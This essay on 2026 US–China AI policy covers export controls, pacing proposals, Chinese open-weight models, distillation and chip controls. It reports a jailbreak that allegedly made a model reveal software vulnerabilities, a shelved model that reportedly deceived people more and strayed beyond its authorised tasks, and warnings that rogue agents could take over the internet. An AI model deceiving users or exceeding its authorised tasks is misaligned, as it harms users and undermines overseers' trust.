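Sacks used DeepSeek in the same way. He said that R1 showed Trump had been right to cancel Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had burdened American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

A claim can be true even if companies profit from it. Transformer's main funder also backed think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI, so both sides have funders with an interest in the outcome. But the history should trouble anyone who worries about regulatory capture. Vance asked his audience to consider who gains when a big company requests a safety rule, and that question also applies to big companies that cite China to avoid such rules.

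A more substantial reply is that the argument gets China wrong. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and is mostly about using AI in factories, science and other industries. Kahn adds that Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. Labels would not slow anyone's research much, but since 2023 companies there have also had to register chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. This is much closer to a "DMV for AI" than anything America had when Sacks used the phrase, although the Chinese tests are largely about political content.

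The claim that China isn't interested in AGI has become harder to defend. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he was devoted to building it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American work on making AI safe. That gives less reason to hope that Chinese labs will slow down on their own. But it also weakens the claim that America can't slow down first, since Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs slowed down.

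The reply with the most practical consequences is that rivalry can be a reason for a deal. Suppose that each country would most like to race while the other slows, would next prefer that both slow, then that both race, and would least like to slow alone. Each then does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get their third choice when they could have had their second. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement that each side can check. The race argument rests on the assumption that China's choice is fixed, which rules out such an agreement.

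Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Thompson that the dilemma is real, but he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a permanent hold over the other. If he is right, a country that slows down first risks less than the argument assumes. And if the danger is an AI that nobody controls, the country that builds it first may not benefit from it.

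A proposal described by Fudan University in Shanghai would have leading labs in several countries pause together if each could confirm that the others had stopped. Verifying this would be the hard part. According to the proposal, a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making anyone much safer. More than a thousand employees of Western AI companies asked the US government in 2026 to back international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI.

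American policy may also affect what China is willing to do. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference said the White House's AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", had made life harder for people in China who wanted safety guardrails.

### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's answer

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and warning that rogue AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Anthropic immediately committed to one part of his three-part plan, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as its own employees, permanently. Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed him that day, as Mok recounts in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (2026). This was quite a change for Altman, who had said at the time of the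 Paris summit that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", Fortune reported.

Mok thought the messages looked almost coordinated, and that the executives' commercial and political interests mattered as well as their fears. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but did not trust the industry to restrain itself. He pointed out that Amodei had not been worried enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to bank regulators, and Karpf replied that bank regulators work only because the government can punish banks.

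Amodei's next proposals partly answered that objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he asked for laws that would let the government block risky training, and for a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

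Amodei had answered that charge in August, when Sacks was complaining about a DMV. He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. Such exemptions weaken the charge, though they would not help a start-up that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic. Kahn replied to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them.

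Teare is not on record about the pacing proposals. He would probably share Sacks's suspicion, since Keen says in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby* that in June Teare accused Amodei and Altman of crying wolf and so inviting the government to control their models. Teare's remarks in February 2025 suggest he would oppose the proposals even without Sacks's warning about China.

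## American controls and Chinese open models in 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter forbidding it to give foreigners access to them without a licence. The ban covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to separate Americans from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all customers that evening, Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

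The government's stated reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Saunders reported in *AIPolitics 21* that Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had told the White House its researchers could make Fable reveal software vulnerabilities it was supposed to withhold. Sacks said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read code and point out its security flaws, which other companies' models would also do. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not published its order, which made it hard for outsiders to judge between the two accounts.

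Commerce soon let Anthropic supply some trusted partners, and it ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. By then it had also told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed its approval for the customers of their frontier models, a broader arrangement that it called voluntary. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages, with the government approving customers one at a time, according to the podcast This Dum Week (2026). The technology analyst Evans (2026) called the restricting and un-restricting a mess with no due process, and said access to the best American models now depended on who had the upper hand in the White House that week.

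### Teare's "payback" editorial

Teare thought the labs had brought this on themselves, commenting, "Payback's a bitch, baby!" He said they had "invited the government into the room" and now it was acting as if it owned the door, the guest list and even the companies' product plans. In Keen's summary of the editorial, Amodei and Altman had spent more than a year exaggerating the dangers of their own technology to get regulation that would protect them from competitors.

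The charge of exaggeration is the easiest part to check, at least for Anthropic's warnings about hacking. In April the company had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at breaking into software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. The danger was therefore real, though Anthropic may have exaggerated part of it.

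The motive is harder to establish, and some of the labs' caution cost them money. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120. Anthropic had also refused to let the Pentagon use its best technology for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded with a designation that threatened much of the company's other American business. A company seeking government protection would be unlikely to start that dispute. Teare also criticised Amodei at the time for "trying to set policy for the government" through a sales contract, according to Keen On's *Is Anthropic Wrong?*.

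In September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is decent evidence that OpenAI takes some risks seriously, but the sacrifice was limited, because a model that deceives its users is a bad product anyway and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

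Altman is also an awkward target for Teare's argument because he had made a similar complaint himself. In April he dismissed Anthropic's handling of Mythos as "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people the bomb shelter. The government nevertheless ended up approving his own company's customers, which suggests that officials were reacting to what the models could do at least as much as to what their makers said about them.

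Anthropic's warnings probably made it an easier target. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) pointed out that the company had warned about advanced AI far more than OpenAI had. Saunders thinks the jailbreak triggered the letter, but that years of warnings had led Washington to see Anthropic's products as a national security matter. Two days before the shutdown, Anthropic had asked the government to take on the power to block unsafe releases. It wanted a transparent process set out in law, but the government acted by sending a letter on a Friday evening. Teare could fairly reply that a government persuaded of the danger may not wait for legislation.

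Two critics of AI regulation, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, went further and argued that Anthropic might gain from the episode, because the government had set a lasting precedent that it could force a model off the market and demand a licence for its return. Saunders finds this too neat an explanation, since it assumes the company had a lot of foresight in a chaotic week. The order also fits badly with the idea of protecting Anthropic from competitors, because it took the company's best products off the market for more than two weeks while its rivals' products stayed on sale.

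### Kimi K3 and the spread of Chinese open models

One of those rivals was Chinese. On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2 under the slogan "Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone". Zhipu must have built the model earlier, but the release was very well timed. GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena, where users vote on which model wrote better code, behind Fable 5, which nobody could use. China AI Dispatch (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also warned that benchmark scores had become close to the weakest evidence about a model.

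Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, in mid-July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet. K3 divides most of them among 896 "experts", sections of the network that handle different inputs, and uses only 16 for each token, so the computing needed per token is closer to that of a model with 50 billion parameters. But running K3 requires keeping all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip holds. Anyone may download K3, but in practice only organisations with a lot of hardware can run it.

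K3 scored 57 on a broad index of ability from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. It also ranked first on Arena for building web pages and won 76% of its head-to-head comparisons, according to AINews (2026). Latent Space's *Kimi K3 2.8T-A50B* (2026) described it as matching Claude Opus 4.8 at the price of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-range model.

That is a much smaller discount than DeepSeek's R1 had offered in 2025. The gap narrowed further in the autumn with K3.1 Pro, which cost $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Willison (2026) reported that it performed about as well as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in Moonshot's own tests. Chinese developers were now competing on quality and openness as well as price.

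K3 sold so well that Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The article explains that open weights help because K3 can spread much further than Moonshot's data centres would allow if other companies can run it on their own chips. *Notable links* (2026) adds that customers can often switch models by changing the connection in their software and keeping the same prompts, so little stops them from leaving OpenAI or Anthropic if an open model is good enough.

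Teare is not on record about K3. In an editorial from about the week it launched, he compared AI companies to bottling plants. According to Keen On's *Who Owns Intelligence?*, he thinks nobody can own human knowledge any more than the world's water, but private companies are best placed to bottle it. In August he said that knowledge "should not be trapped inside experts, institutions, or companies", according to Keen On's *Let Them Eat Intelligence*. Keen's notes on the two editorials do not mention Chinese models.

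### Distillation and the dispute in Washington

American labs complained that Chinese developers had improved their models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This requires an account, or perhaps thousands of them, but not access to the stronger model's weights. The developer still has to train its own model, but it saves much of the work of producing good training examples.

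Anthropic complained early in 2026 that the leading Chinese labs were doing this on a large scale. "Of course they are," Evans (2026) said in March, arguing that they would use any advantage, particularly if America denied them the best chips. He thought the practice helped explain how Chinese models could be so good without comparable spending. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reported that American companies wanted Washington to regulate it. The paper put Chinese models at about 90% of the capabilities of American ones.

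After Moonshot's K3, the debate shifted from how Chinese labs train their models to whether Americans should be able to use them. The Trump administration was reportedly pushing to shut Chinese open-weight models out of the American market, according to Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* (2026). The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 29, 2026* (2026) reported that the White House also claimed Moonshot had trained K3 on banned chips.

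Weber and Renbarger (2026) reported in *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI* that this left OpenAI and Anthropic isolated, because many of their own customers wanted the cheaper models. Nvidia published an open letter to policymakers in favour of open weights, which CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discusses. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, suggested that the government create enough legal doubt about Chinese models to deter companies from using them. According to The AI Daily Brief, Sacks answered that this would corrode the rule of law, and accused the closed labs of regulatory capture. Although Sacks had often cited China as a reason not to regulate American AI, his defence of access to Chinese models was consistent with his dislike of concentrated control. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote in August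 that frontier AI "is too powerful to centralize".

Teare was also suspicious of the closed labs. In July he accused them of backing a bill in Congress for an AI "kill switch" in order to make their dominance permanent, according to Keen On. In the same conversation he responded to the open letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In Keen's paraphrase, Chinese labs that couldn't get enough Nvidia chips had learned to train cheaply by distilling American models, so Huang's support for open models might hurt Nvidia's sales.

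The first half of this is plausible, although distillation would tempt even a lab with plenty of chips. The second half is doubtful. Every company that runs its own copy of K3 needs chips, and many will buy or rent Nvidia's. If cheap open models attract enough new users, Nvidia gains, much as it did after R1. Moonshot's shortage of capacity suggests that the demand exists.

### Chip export controls from 2022 to 2026

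Teare's remark is about the effect of the chip controls, but he is not on record as saying whether America should keep them. The US government has changed its position on the controls several times.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designs the H800, a version with slower connections between chips. |
| October 2023 | The US extends the ban to the H800. Nvidia designs the much weaker H20. |
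| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on AI chip sales to most other countries as well. The Trump administration drops the plan in May. |
| April 2025 | The US blocks sales of the H20 to China. |
| August 2025 | The US allows them again, in return for 15% of the revenue. |
| September 2025 | China tells its companies not to buy the H20. |
| December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw computing speed, to approved Chinese customers for 25% of the revenue. |
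| January 2026 | The Commerce Department writes the H200 decision into its rules. |

Nvidia had long argued that the controls did not work and that they helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, the Taipei Times (2025) reported when the US blocked the H20. Sacks made a related case inside the administration for selling China as many chips as possible, so that its developers would stay "addicted" to American technology and Huawei would have fewer customers, according to The Washington Post's *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*.

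China's reaction to the H20 counts against Sacks's plan. Nvidia lobbied all summer for its licences, and then China's internet regulator banned companies from buying the chips, as Saari recounts. Beijing seems to have decided it wanted its own chip industry more than the H20. Opponents of the controls can say that the controls led Beijing to this decision, and they may be right, but removing the controls now would not necessarily reverse it.

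The changes also made American policy look odd by June 2026. Ball called it "simply cartoonish" that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China was trying to stop Britain from using Anthropic's best models.

### Whether the chip controls work

DeepSeek's engineering is the best evidence that the controls made Chinese labs more efficient. The H800's slow connections could leave chips idle while they waited for data from each other. For V3, the model underlying R1, DeepSeek wrote specialised code to send data while the chips were still calculating, and it limited how many machines each token could be sent to. A company with unrestricted chips would have had less reason to do this work. But DeepSeek published these methods, and American labs could use them on better chips.

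In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 came out months after the American models it was compared with and was somewhat weaker, so its low cost was roughly in line with that trend. He argued that companies would spend any savings on training still better models, and that the most powerful ones would eventually need millions of chips. He expected the controls to matter when the contest reached a scale at which smuggling and clever engineering could not make up for a shortage of chips, though they were always unlikely to stop China from making one good model for a few million dollars.

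Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and would benefit if DeepSeek had fewer chips, but DeepSeek's own statements support him. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company acknowledged that its new model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. The model also had to write longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so each answer took more computing power.

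The shortage continued into 2026. Chris McGuire, a former American official who defends the controls in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, cited Moonshot's lack of capacity as evidence that they were still a viable strategy. The White House's claim about K3 is harder for either side to use as evidence. If Moonshot did train the model on banned chips, the controls failed to stop it from getting them, but it also thought American chips were worth the trouble.

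In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, but these caveats are unlikely to account for a fourteenfold difference. Huawei is making some progress. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). However, running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

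The controls seem to limit how much computing power China has, which was their direct purpose, but they have not stopped Chinese labs from producing models close to the American frontier. One reason is distillation. A lab can buy answers from an American model without buying an American chip, and stricter chip rules would not prevent that.

Teare also sees a Chinese advantage in clean energy, which AI data centres need in enormous quantities. In an episode apparently from late 2025, he agreed with *The Economist* that China was a decade or more ahead of America in this field, according to Keen On America. He still expected that "everyone will win" from AI, America included. He has a point about energy, since cheap electricity makes it easier to run large numbers of less efficient chips. But Horinger has little capacity even though energy is abundant in Inner Mongolia, where it is located,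 and Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of good chips.
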